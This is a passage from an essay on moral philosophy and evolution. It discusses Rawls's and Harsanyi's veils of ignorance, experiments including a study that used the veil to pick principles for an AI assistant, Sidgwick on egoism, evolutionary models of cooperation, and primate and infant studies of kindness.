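Without a veil, the better-off person prefers A at any concern weight from 0 to 1, since A gives her 5 more and the other person only 2 less. The worse-off person prefers A only if his concern weight is above 0.4. Behind Harsanyi's veil, both would choose A, because an even chance of 10 or 2 averages 6 and an even chance of 5 or 4 averages 4.5. The even odds make a completely selfish chooser act as though she had a concern weight of 1.

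Rawls's choosers would protect the worst position and choose B. A is better on average only if the chance of ending up worse off is below five in seven, and they don't know the odds. Rawls also thought they should be cautious because they are choosing the basic institutions they will live under for life, and the worst outcome might be intolerable. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties. They would then accept social and economic inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged and were attached to positions open to everyone on fair terms. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes this conclusion to pessimism and an aversion to risk.

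Harsanyi objected that always guarding against the worst outcome would be absurd in ordinary life. A New Yorker offered a wonderful job in Chicago would have to take a dreary one at home instead, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls could answer that he never proposed the rule for ordinary life, but he would then have to show that the choice of institutions is special enough to justify it.

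Caution can also lead someone who averages to choose B. Suppose the numbers in the table are incomes in thousands of euros. Moving from B to A doubles the better-off person's income and halves the other's. If every doubling is worth the same to the chooser, the two changes cancel out and she has no preference. If each doubling is worth less than the one before, she picks B. The two rules still differ in general. If A gave 1,000 and 3.9, protecting the worst-off would still favour B, but someone who averaged would choose B only if she were extremely afraid of risk.

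Hiding people's positions therefore removes one source of disagreement but doesn't settle which principle they should choose. Neither Harsanyi's chooser nor Rawls's is favouring herself, yet they choose different principles. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that philosophers who have applied the veil to medical rationing have also reached different conclusions.

The designer of the veil must also decide who is behind it. If the choosers might turn out to be severely disabled, they have a reason to provide for the person with nothing to offer, whom Gauthier left out. Rawls set such cases aside and assumed that everyone could take a full part in society. Other critics complain that the veil ignores too much of real life. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a text on justice, partly agrees with them but defends the veil as a way for people to notice how their own concerns bias their thinking.

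### What people choose behind a veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested how the exercise affects moral judgement in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, which reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One case was the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a sixth into its path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of surviving, and not pushing would give them a one-in-six chance. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and approved of pushing more often than participants who had not done the exercise.

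Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and a policy question about self-driving cars that might have to kill their passenger to save nine pedestrians. In one experiment with 735 people, participants who imagined an equal chance of being each person were more willing to let the car sacrifice its passenger than a comparison group who imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups worked with probabilities, and neither doing sums nor imagining other people's situations seems to explain the effect.

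In an early report on this work, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2017) called their results "contrary to the Rawlsian account". Greene, Huang and Bazerman go further in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, arguing that the findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. This conclusion is too quick, because the exercise uses Harsanyi's veil, which gives people the equal odds that Rawls refused to give them. With equal odds, saving five rather than one follows from arithmetic. The interesting result is that people carry the answer over to a case in which they have nothing to gain.

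The Covid-19 pandemic provided a case that bore more directly on participants' own interests. Americans judged whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. In the larger of two experiments, which analysed 1,256 people, 61% of those who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient approved of choosing the younger one, compared with 53% of those who only judged the case. Among participants aged 60 or over, approval was 62% with the imagining exercise and 33% without it. With the exercise, the researchers no longer detected a difference between age groups.

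This looks like the removal of a self-favouring bias, but only 110 participants were over 60, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The older participants also answered differently from the young ones behind the veil. When asked what they would want for themselves if they might be either patient, 62% of them chose the younger patient, compared with 83% of participants aged 30 or under. The older participants may have found it hard to imagine being 25, or they may have valued the years after 65 more highly.

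In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) obtained a result closer to Rawls's prediction. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a game in which players harvested trees, some from much poorer fields than others. An AI assistant could help either the most disadvantaged players or those in the richer fields, where it would collect the most trees. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose the assistant's principle, and others did not.

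People who did not know their own position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off in four of the five studies. In a study of 890 people, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. If half of the informed participants had chosen that principle, about 72% of the uninformed would have. The participants then received a new position and said what they would choose for another round. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off would now lose by it. In this group, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, those who had done so behind the veil were no more likely to keep their choice (29% compared with 33%).

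Weidinger and colleagues think that the veil led people to consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for less than 7%. However, participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been rationalizing. The veil also affected choices when participants knew that the other players were computer programs, which is odd if they were trying to be fair to someone. The effect disappeared in the study that replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so a phrase such as "most disadvantaged" may have caused some of it.

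Continuing to favor the worst-off also required little sacrifice, because the extra round was hypothetical. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said they had tested only one harvesting scenario and would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and cultures.

In both sets of experiments, hiding people's positions changed what they chose, but in different directions. When people had equal odds of living or dying, they became more likely to save the most people. When they had to choose between helping the disadvantaged and collecting the most trees, they became more likely to help the disadvantaged. Weidinger and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which participants favoured a compromise that guaranteed everyone a minimum and, above that, made the total as large as possible. In the two-person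 case, a minimum of 3 would select B and a minimum of 2 would select A.

### If no one is special, does everyone count equally?

Sidgwick thought that careful reflection leads to equal concern. He held it self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. He added that a rational being should aim at good in general, not merely at some part of it. By these principles, Ana should give Ben's gains the same weight as her own.

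The claim that no one is special does not by itself lead Ana to equal concern. It rules out a principle with her name in it, such as "Ana's interests matter most". But people's interests would also have equal weight if they all had none, and from the point of view of a universe without wishes, nobody's good might matter. Smith's runners are equal too, in that each may try to win under the same rules. And if everyone had a reason to look after himself, Ana would be no more special than Ben. She must also accept that a person's good matters to more than that person. Sidgwick's second principle supplies this premise, which does not follow from his first.

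Equal concern also puts some strain on personal affections. A mother does not love her child because her love contributes to the general good. Sidgwick could reply that it does contribute, and so is justified from the point of view of the universe. Bernard Williams, in *The point of view of the universe* (2009), argued that such a theory separates the justification of a person's dispositions from the dispositions themselves, which make her who she is. When the mother reflected on the theory, she would have to regard her love as a useful device. Sidgwick even concluded that it might sometimes be best if most people did not accept his theory, which is awkward if the theory is a correct account of how to live.

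### The egoist's reply

Sidgwick knew that an egoist could avoid the argument for impartiality. If she claims that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, she has to admit that an equal amount of anyone else's is just as good. But she may instead hold an observer-centred goal, saying only that each person ought to pursue their own happiness. Sidgwick could find no contradiction in this. He thought that the distinction between one person and another was real and fundamental, and he did not see how to prove that it should not also be fundamental in deciding what to aim at.

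Sidgwick was also attracted to the egoist's principle. Seeking one's own happiness seemed to him as reasonable as seeking everyone's, and in this life the two sometimes conflict. Philosophers call this his dualism of practical reason. In the helping game, the egoist's concern weight should be 0 and the weight of someone seeking everyone's happiness should be 1, while most people's weights are somewhere in between. A God who rewarded self-sacrifice would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick did not think ethics could establish that such a God exists. He ended the first edition of his book by declaring that the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound to fail. He later softened the wording but did not find a solution.

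Sidgwick raised another possible problem for the egoist. She gives up pleasures today for the sake of herself in thirty years, and one can ask why she should, just as she asks why she should give anything up for Ben. Thomas Nagel developed a similar comparison in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it now, even if she has no wish to speak it now. Nagel thought that she recognises this reason because she sees the present as one time among others that are equally real. He argued that if she likewise sees herself as one person among others who are equally real, she should recognise reasons that come from their needs.

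The familiar question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" illustrates his idea. Suppose a driver blocks his neighbour's gate. If someone blocked the driver's own gate, he would resent it as well as dislike it, and resenting it involves thinking that the other person had a reason to park elsewhere. If that reason is that a person needs to get out, the driver has the same reason not to block his neighbour's gate.

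A thoroughgoing egoist can answer by giving up resentment. A chess player understands that her opponent has every reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to help him. The egoist can see all of life this way, admitting that other people have reasons but denying that these are reasons for her. Nagel later gave up the strongest version of his view. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he allowed that a man may have a good reason to climb Kilimanjaro without everyone else having a reason to help him. He still thought that severe pain gives other people a reason to relieve it.

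Few people manage to be this kind of egoist, because it requires them to stop complaining that they deserve more. The egoist can want Ben's money and try to get it, but she cannot tell him that she deserves it and expect him to care. Ana does tell him that, and argues that hours should count for more than money. Ben can then ask whether she would still think so if he had worked the hours.

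## How could restraints on self-interest have evolved?

Ben's question can trouble Ana only if she cares about being fair, and natural selection seems unlikely to produce people who do. The book chapter *The evolution of morality* imagines a herd of antelopes that run when they see a lion. If a mutation makes one of them hang back to give slower animals a better chance, lions will probably eat it before it has had many offspring, and the mutation will disappear. Darwin saw the same problem with human courage, since the men who always went willingly to the front would die in larger numbers than the others and often leave no children.

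In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) measures the gains and losses from helping in fitness, which depends on reproduction for genes and on imitation for customs, so the same problem arises for both. Suppose people in a large population meet at random, and each can give up 1 unit of fitness to give the other 3. If half of them help, everyone receives 1.5 on average, but helpers also lose 1. Refusers stay ahead by 1 whatever the proportion of helpers, so they multiply until nobody helps, even though this leaves everyone worse off.

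### When does helping pay?

Helping can evolve if enough of the benefit goes to other helpers. The simplest case is helping relatives, because full brothers have an even chance of sharing a particular gene by descent. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins. By Hamilton's rule, helping evolves in the helping game only if relatedness is above 1/3, so half-brothers (1/4) are not closely enough related.

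The animals don't need to know who their relatives are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that helping whoever lives nearby often means helping relatives, and that cuckoos exploit birds that feed any chick in their nest. Kinship isn't essential either. If a gene for helping also made animals prefer a particular feeding ground, helpers would meet there and help one another, so the gene could spread even if they were unrelated.

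The biologist Robert Trivers proposed direct reciprocity in 1971 to explain help between unrelated animals. Suppose that some players always refuse to help, while others play tit-for-tat: they help at the first meeting and then copy whatever their partner did last time. A refuser who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 3 once and nothing afterwards. Two tit-for-tat players each gain 2 at every meeting. If the chance of another meeting is always 1/3, they can expect 1.5 meetings, so each also gains 3 on average. Among tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat does better than refusing only when the chance is above 1/3. The threshold was lower in the earlier example, at 1/7, because that pair had concern weights of 0.2, while the players here don't care about each other.

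Indirect reciprocity works even if the same two people never meet again. Helpers help everyone except those they know to be refusers, so a refuser surrounded by helpers gets 3 from each one who hasn't heard about him. If one helper in three has heard, he averages 2, the same as the helpers get. Helping can therefore persist only if the chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds 1/3. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency.

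A chance above 1/3 stops a few refusers from spreading among helpers, but it does not explain how helping became common in the first place. Nowak's formulas also cover harder tests, and with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 they give these thresholds:

| Mechanism | A few refusers cannot spread among helpers | Helpers do better when they are half the population | A lone helper's line has better than chance odds of taking over |
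|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection (relatedness) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity (chance of another round) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Indirect reciprocity (chance of knowing a reputation) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

These simplified calculations include only one kind of helper and people who always refuse to help, with fixed costs and benefits, and they leave out the details of sexual inheritance. The last column also assumes that differences in fitness are small. The reciprocity models assume that nobody makes a mistake, but a single accidental refusal between two tit-for-tat players can set off a long series of retaliations. A more generous strategy forgives some refusals, and with these numbers it would forgive two out of three.

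The reputation model also treats everyone as simply good or bad. Nowak noted in 2006 that nobody had found an exact solution for the realistic case, in which people hold different opinions of the same person. Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues made some progress in 2024. In their models, people can form their own opinions of each other and still cooperate if they judge others on several observations and tolerate an occasional bad act.

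Clear cases of reciprocity among animals are fairly rare. The best known involves vampire bats, which die if they go without food for more than a couple of days. Bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and they are more likely to feed those that have recently fed them. In 2025, Alexis Earl, Dustin Rubenstein and colleagues added a case from about twenty years of observations of superb starlings in Kenya. The starlings preferred to help relatives raise their young, but they often helped unrelated birds too, and some pairs swapped the roles of parent and helper over the years. It takes a long study to notice this, so reciprocity may be more common than it looks.

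These mechanisms explain how helping others could evolve, and perhaps how real concern for them could. But a bat that feeds its neighbour presumably does not think it ought to, and an account of morality must also explain why people judge one another and themselves.

### Cheats, grudgers and saints

J. L. Mackie thought a story from Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* might help explain how restraints on self-interest evolved. Some birds suffer from dangerous ticks and need other birds to remove them from the tops of their heads, which they can't reach themselves. "Suckers" groom any bird that needs it. "Cheats" accept grooming but never return it. "Grudgers" groom strangers and birds that have groomed them, but never again groom a bird that has cheated them. If there are only suckers and cheats, the cheats take over, even if the ticks then kill them all. With grudgers present, the population may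 settle on either cheating or grudging, and grudgers win if they start above some critical proportion.

We can estimate that proportion from Nowak's numbers, because a grudger does exactly as well against a cheat as a tit-for-tat player does. If there are no suckers and players have an even chance of meeting again, grudgers must make up half the population. If the chance is nine in ten, about one in eighteen is enough.

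Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, argued that natural selection can act between groups, a conclusion Dawkins had resisted. Suppose the birds live in isolated valleys, where some populations become all cheats and others all grudgers. The ticks then wipe out the cheats, and grudgers recolonise the empty valleys. Mackie counted this as selection between groups because the cheats die as a result of taking over a valley completely. Dawkins agreed that such cases could occur but stressed that the populations would need to be isolated.

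Group selection requires groups to be isolated, a condition that is hard for humans to meet. In Nowak's model, helping that gives the recipient three times what the helper loses can evolve only if the largest possible group has fewer than twice as many members as there are groups. If groups can grow to 50 members, there must be more than 25 of them. If each group also takes in even two migrants during its lifetime, helping at this ratio cannot evolve, however many groups there are. A custom of helping might survive migration better than a gene for it, because newcomers can learn the custom.

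Mackie also noticed that suckers behave like saints, who repay evil with good, and that this endangers everyone else. Suppose birds meet each partner ten times on average, and the population is 70% suckers, 20% grudgers and 10% cheats. A cheat then gains 21.6 per partner and a grudger 17.9, so cheating spreads. With 20% suckers and 70% grudgers, a cheat gains only 8.1, while a grudger still gains 17.9. Mackie remarked that this seemed to support Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality, but he thought there was little practical danger because people find it easier to preach saintliness than to practise it. He also warned against applying conclusions from such models directly to human life.

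The model suggests that selection would favour resentment of cheats as well as kindness. But grudgers do what benefits them, so the model contains no selfishness for a rule to overcome.

### What the neighbours will do

The biologist Richard Alexander argued that reputation is central to human morality. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he described moral systems as systems of indirect reciprocity, in which people watch how others treat third parties and use what they see to decide whom to help. He thought of conscience as an inner guide to how far a person can pursue her own interests without running too great a risk. In his view, it corrects her short-sightedness by making her weigh an immediate gain, such as money she could take, against the harm to her reputation if others hear about it.

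People can rarely be sure that nobody is looking, which limits the freedom to cheat in secret that such a conscience would seem to leave Hume's knave. Suppose that refusing to help saves someone 1 today, but that if word gets out she will lose 2 at each of her next ten meetings. Refusing leaves her better off on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in twenty. Since people are bad at judging small risks, a conscience that errs towards honesty may serve them better than calculating each time.

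Part of the evidence for Alexander's account is that people take a keen interest in gossip about matters that do not affect them. Nowak also cites experiments in which more helpful people are more likely to receive help. These findings suggest that people now benefit from a reputation for helpfulness, which makes the account credible but does not show that moral judgement began this way.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm emphasised force. Among our closest ape relatives, dominant individuals take what they want from weaker ones, whereas many small foraging societies let nobody give orders. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm argued that maintaining this equality takes constant effort. The weaker members unite against anyone who tries to dominate them, first with ridicule, then with shunning, expulsion and occasionally execution. The band as a whole thus restrains its members by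 force, which Hobbes thought only a sovereign could do.

One of Boehm's examples comes from Colin Turnbull's account of the Mbuti, who hunt with nets in the forests of Central Africa. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's, so the fleeing animals reached it first. When the others found out, they mocked him, and he answered that he was a chief and deserved better. They told him he could go and be a chief somewhere else. Cephu's small group could not have hunted well alone, so he apologised and gave up the meat.

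Boehm thought that thousands of generations of such treatment shaped the human conscience. People who could not control their greed or aggression lost their allies, and sometimes their lives, and so left fewer children than people who could. In *Moral Origins* (2012), he reviewed reports on fifty foraging societies that he considered most like those of the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. For about half of them, he found reports of groups putting an offender to death.

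Of these theories, Boehm's best fits the view that morality corrects self-interest. In his account, early rules stop strong people from taking what belongs to others, and conscience develops because the rules are enforced. But his evidence comes from recent foragers, many of whom have lived for centuries beside farmers, traders and states. Even a society that executes offenders may do so only once in a generation, and it is hard to know how much such rare executions changed human nature. Everyone would also prefer somebody else to confront the bully. Acting together spreads the risk, and ridicule takes little effort, so this reluctance may be a smaller problem for gossip than for killing.

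### Needing a partner

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that early humans came to depend on foods that they could obtain only by working together. A hunter who will need his partner next week has a reason to feed her today. If more than a third of whatever she gains comes back to him through later hunts, he benefits from giving up 1 unit so that she gains 3, even if she never thinks of returning the favour. Concern for her welfare would then be a useful trait.

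Tomasello thought that hunting together also taught people to see themselves as one partner among others. Whoever drives the animals has to do it properly, and whoever waits with the spear has to stay put, no matter who has which job. Partners who commit themselves to a hunt can therefore protest when one of them slacks. Much later, when people lived in larger, competing groups, they extended such standards to everyone in their group.

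The evidence comes mainly from comparing children with chimpanzees. Katharina Hamann, Felix Warneken, Michael Tomasello and a colleague reported in 2011 that when three-year-olds had worked together for toys and one child ended up with more, that child often evened out the shares. Children did this less when they had worked separately or simply found the toys. Working together made little difference to how chimpanzees shared food. This is good evidence that collaboration prompts human children to share, though these children were growing up among adults who value sharing.

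On Tomasello's account, dependence on others had changed what was in people's interest, and had probably made them more sympathetic, before morality began to restrain them, so morality did not arise to restrain selfish individuals. A joint commitment does restrain a hunter who sees a rabbit he could catch alone and is tempted to leave his partner waiting, but that hunter already has a reason to value the partnership.

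Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, also begin with cooperation but put more weight on the freedom to leave a partner. In the tit-for-tat model, the only response to a cheating partner is to stop helping him, but in real life one can often find a better partner. On coral reefs, for example, small fish eat parasites off larger ones and sometimes cheat by taking a bite of mucus. The larger fish then swim off to another cleaner, which makes cheating unprofitable without any need for punishment.

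This freedom could explain why people care about fair shares as well as about cooperating. If Ana and Ben could work only with each other, almost any division of their 1,000 euros would leave both better off than if they restored no boat. Now suppose there are many equally capable boat restorers, and any two can make 1,000 euros together. If Ana offers Ben 300, somebody else can offer him 400 and still do well. If she offers him 700, she gives away money that other partners would have let her keep. Competition therefore pushes offers towards 500. If some restorers were more skilled, and so more valuable to other partners, it would push their shares higher. Baumard and colleagues argue that people who valued such divisions in themselves would have attracted partners without being exploited.

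Baumard and colleagues' theory offers an answer to the objection that Gauthier gave no clear reason why people should be bound by a bargain they never made. They say people behave as if they had made one because selection favoured those who behaved that way. They also distinguish fairness from concern. Parents and friends help according to how much they value a person's welfare, which is roughly what the concern weight measures, so they favour some people over others. Fairness can lead someone to give a share to a person whose welfare she doesn't value at all.

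People do choose partners in this way. Baumard and colleagues cite research on medieval merchants and New York diamond dealers, who traded valuable goods without binding institutions because anyone who cheated would lose future business. In a 2008 experiment, 122 secondary school students divided money anonymously and then guessed how their classmates had divided it. They guessed better than chance, especially about friends and classmates they disliked, and the more generous students tended to be friends with one another. This suggests that people can read each other's dispositions to some extent, as Gauthier's argument requires.

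Hunter-gatherers also move between groups often. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, camps are unstable, and one party to a quarrel often moves away without admitting that there is a quarrel. The Chenchu of India can also move, but they usually have only two or three other groups to join, and none of these may keep a notoriously selfish man for long. Such movement weakens group selection but allows partner choice to operate.

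Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, let people choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. When the partners were equally fair, people typically chose the richer one. But they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change. This makes sense for someone seeking future benefits, because a rich, stingy partner may lose the money and still be stingy. Fairness does not always win, though. In another study, children avoided partners who were fair but inefficient (*Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game*).

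The most serious difficulty is that competition for partners rewards people for offering whatever terms others will accept, and those terms may be unfair. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* gives the example of a community where people consider it honest to give a low-born hunting partner no more than a third of the game. A high-born hunter who felt a need to share equally would be giving away meat for no gain in reputation. The paper suggests that calculation, together with a wish for a good image and for self-esteem, could explain fair behaviour without an evolved preference for fair outcomes.

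Partner choice also explains some moral ideas better than others. Warneken's commentary on the theory, *From partner choice to equity*, objects that people often consider it fair to set merit aside and help those in need. *The costs of being consequentialist* reports that people preferred to cooperate with someone who refused to sacrifice one person to save several. But when the dilemma was about helping everyone impartially, they did not cooperate more with those who rejected the impartial answer. People with nothing to offer are as much of a problem for this theory as for Gauthier's, because nobody competes to have them as partners.

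### Repairing unreliable kindness

Philip Kitcher traces the original problem to the limits of kindness. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he imagines early human ancestors living much as chimpanzees and bonobos do now, in mixed groups of adults where the weak need allies. They could not work out which alliances would help them, so selection gave them a tendency to respond to what a companion wanted without calculating the benefit. Their concern for others was real but limited and unstable. An ape might give an ally's wants a weight of 0.5 on most days, but only 0.1 when there is ripe fruit in front of them both.

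Kitcher calls the second kind of day an altruism failure, in which someone who can respond to another's needs does not. Such failures constantly threatened to break up the group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, the animals had to keep making peace, like chimpanzees that groom each other for far longer than cleanliness requires. This took time and energy and kept groups small. A capacity to make and follow rules, backed by guilt and resentment, then made kindness more dependable, so larger groups could hold together. Over thousands of years, cultures developed these early rules into today's moral codes.

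Kitcher's account closely matches the corrective account, with limited sympathy as the fault and rules as the remedy. It also allows for moral rules that have little to do with greed, since a group trying to keep the peace will worry about loyalty, violence and sex. The evidence for it is limited, however. Living apes show that unstable alliances and laborious peacemaking can exist without rules, but they don't show that rules arose to replace grooming as a way of making peace. Kitcher also needs to explain why individuals who followed the rules left more offspring. Reputation is again the explanation, since those who kept the rules became known as good coalition partners and received the benefits of membership.

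### Choosing sides

All these theories of cooperation try to explain why people behave well. The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban think the theories should instead explain why people condemn others, including strangers who have done them no harm. In *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013), they propose that moral condemnation helps bystanders choose the same side as other bystanders in a dispute.

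If two people in a village of twenty fight over a goat, the other eighteen can all support the more powerful one. This ends the fight quickly but teaches powerful people that they can take any goat they like. The eighteen could instead each support their own friend, but if they split nine against nine, the fight grows and bystanders get hurt. The Center for Humans and Nature's essay *Morality* describes a theory in which moral judgement offers another way to choose sides. If everyone opposes whoever did something wrong, such as entering the other's yard at night, they end up on the same side without giving anyone permanent power, because they may take the opposite side in the next dispute.

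The theory explains impartiality as a way for bystanders to coordinate. They ignore who the disputants are, but need not care equally about them. The theory also explains why people often judge an action itself rather than its intended results, as when they condemn pushing one person off a footbridge to save five. Bystanders can all see the push, but they may disagree about what would have happened without it. Even a rule against a harmless act can help bystanders coordinate if everyone knows the rule. *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* argues that such judgements undermine the cooperation theories, and that condemning people can benefit observers even when it harms others.

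On this view, restraint came after people began to gang up on wrongdoers, which made wrongdoing dangerous. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of Morality*, suggest that conscience may work partly as a defence against punishment by third parties. A man leaves his neighbour's goat alone because he expects the village to turn on him. The check on his selfishness is only a by-product of the bystanders' wish to avoid fighting one another.

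One objection is that the theory does not explain why the same rules turn up so often. If bystanders need only a signal that everyone can observe, they could oppose whoever spoke first. Yet rules against theft, assault and broken promises are much more common than rules as arbitrary as that. DeScioli and Kurzban could answer that people argue over which rules to adopt and support those that protect them, and that nearly everyone wants protection from thieves. That is plausible, but then conflicting interests explain the content of the rules after all.

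Defenders of partner choice can also explain the footbridge judgement. If people prefer partners who would refuse to sacrifice them to save a larger number, as the cooperation experiments in *The costs of being consequentialist* suggest, then condemning the push is a good way to attract partners. Bystanders also often support their friends, whatever the friends have done. Defenders of side-taking can accept this, because a strategy can evolve without people using it every time, but it leaves open how much morality affects which side people take in real quarrels.

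### Restraint and profit

According to all of these theories, moral people, or their genes or groups, benefited from being moral. That alone does not count against the corrective account, since a restraint that never benefited anyone who had it would be unlikely to spread. The claim about origin depends on what problem existed before people had moral rules. Boehm thinks it was domination by the strong, and Kitcher thinks it was that people's concern for others kept failing. Both theories, if true, support the claim that morality arose to correct self-interest or limited sympathy.

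Alexander supports a weaker version of the claim that morality corrects self-interest. His moral person gives up a gain today for larger gains later, much as Hume's property owners restrain their desire for gain because restraint satisfies it better. Baumard and colleagues move further from the claim, because their fair person competes successfully in a market for partners. She may sincerely want equal shares, and her sincerity may be what attracts partners, but the theory explains her fairness by how it benefits her. Tomasello's view falls between these two. In his account, interests already overlap before any rule is needed, and commitments hold people to those shared interests when someone is tempted to leave a stag hunt to chase a rabbit.

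The theories could also be true together, and Baumard and colleagues allow that humans may have both altruistic and mutualistic moral dispositions. Cephu's story fits several of the theories. His companions restrained his greed, as Boehm says, but they did it by threatening to stop hunting with him, which is partner choice, and their agreement about what he had done kept the camp from splitting, as DeScioli and Kurzban would expect. The story doesn't show which of these came first, because the hunters' behavior would look the same in any case, and there are no fossils that record the order. If people first condemned one another to avoid taking opposite sides, and only later to restrain greed, then the corrective account describes a use of morality but is wrong about its origin.

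## Are people selfish first and moral afterwards?

The evolutionary theories disagree about what people were like before they had moral rules, and living people and animals offer some evidence. But "selfish first" can mean selfish earlier in evolution, earlier in childhood, or in the first few seconds of a decision, and one of these can be true without the others. Infants could be kind even if they descend from selfish animals, and an adult who shares without thinking may have learned to do so at school.

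### Huxley's garden

Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who publicly defended Darwin, thought that morality has to work against nature. In *Evolution and Ethics* (1893–94), he compared society to a walled garden. Plants that would lose the struggle for existence outside can grow there, but only while a gardener keeps pulling up the weeds. He thought people likewise have to keep resisting the self-assertion that helped their ancestors survive. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams was harsher. *Primates, philosophers and the biological basis of morality* (Pigliucci, 2007) quotes him as calling morality "an accidental capability produced, in its boundless stupidity, by a biological process" that normally works against morality.

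Darwin himself disagreed, writing in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. The Confucian philosopher Mencius, whom Xunzi opposed, had taken a similar view of human beings in the fourth century BCE. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not because they wanted the parents' gratitude or a good name. He did not claim that everyone would act on these feelings, which he called sprouts that grow into virtues if people tend them.

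The primatologist Frans de Waal took Darwin's side in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006). He coined the term "veneer theory" for the view that morality is a thin cultural layer over a selfish nature, and he blamed Huxley for that view. He argued against it by describing chimpanzees that put an arm around a companion who has just been in a fight, and that share food more readily with those who groomed them earlier. He also cited rhesus monkeys that stopped pulling a chain for food once they saw that pulling it gave another monkey an electric shock.

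Pigliucci finds it difficult to explain the rhesus monkeys' behaviour as anything but true sympathy. However, a monkey that merely disliked the sight and sound of another in pain would also have left the chain alone. De Waal's evidence about fairness has a similar weakness. Capuchin monkeys often refused a reward after seeing another monkey get a better one, but they were objecting to getting less, which a selfish animal might do too. According to a 2007 review of *Primates and Philosophers* in *PaleoAnthropology*, some of de Waal's crucial examples, such as females who make peace between feuding males, come only from captive apes.

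De Waal thought that apes share our moral feelings and some of our social pressure but very little of our reasoned judgement, and he did not claim that they have a full morality. Philip Kitcher, one of four writers who replied to him in the same book, suspected that veneer theory was a straw man. He thought that every interesting view lay between it and the claim that our ancestors already had morality in its essentials. He wanted to know exactly what kinds of concern chimpanzees have before anyone called human morality a direct outgrowth of those concerns. Robert Wright, another of the four, suggested that the veneer might itself be genetic, so that people naturally present self-serving conduct as moral.

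Christine Korsgaard argued that humans differ from other animals because they can ask whether a motive is a good reason to act, and can refuse to act on it. She also doubted that most animals can be selfish at all, since pursuing self-interest requires some idea of what is good for oneself over a lifetime, and a hungry dog just wants the meat. Peter Singer accepted that moral feelings evolved but thought that reasoning carries people beyond them, just as the ability to count leads to mathematics that never helped anyone survive. On his view, impartial morality is a late addition. This may explain why Pigliucci considers Singer the closest of the four to de Waal, while the reviewer in *PaleoAnthropology* considers him the only one who defends veneer theory.

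De Waal was probably unfair to Huxley, too. In a note to his lecture, Huxley wrote that social life and its ethics are, strictly speaking, "part and parcel of the general process of evolution". He traced conscience to family affection, imitation and sympathy, and called it "the man within", a phrase he borrowed from Adam Smith. His main point was that success in the struggle for existence is no guide to how people ought to live. Someone could accept this and still think people are naturally kind.

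In a discussion of Railton's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?* (2010), de Waal accused veneer theorists of inferring from the harshness of natural selection that people are selfish, and Railton agreed that this was a mistake. But we can't infer from Darwinian theory how kind people are, either.

### Do babies prefer kindness?

Babies have had little time to learn rules. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed them a wooden shape with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. They showed no such preference when the shape had no eyes and did not move by itself.

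This study inspired many others, but the largest attempt to replicate its main result failed. For *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a project of the research network ManyBabies, researchers including Hamlin tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories. They could use the results from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Only 49% preferred the helper, about as many as if they had chosen at random.

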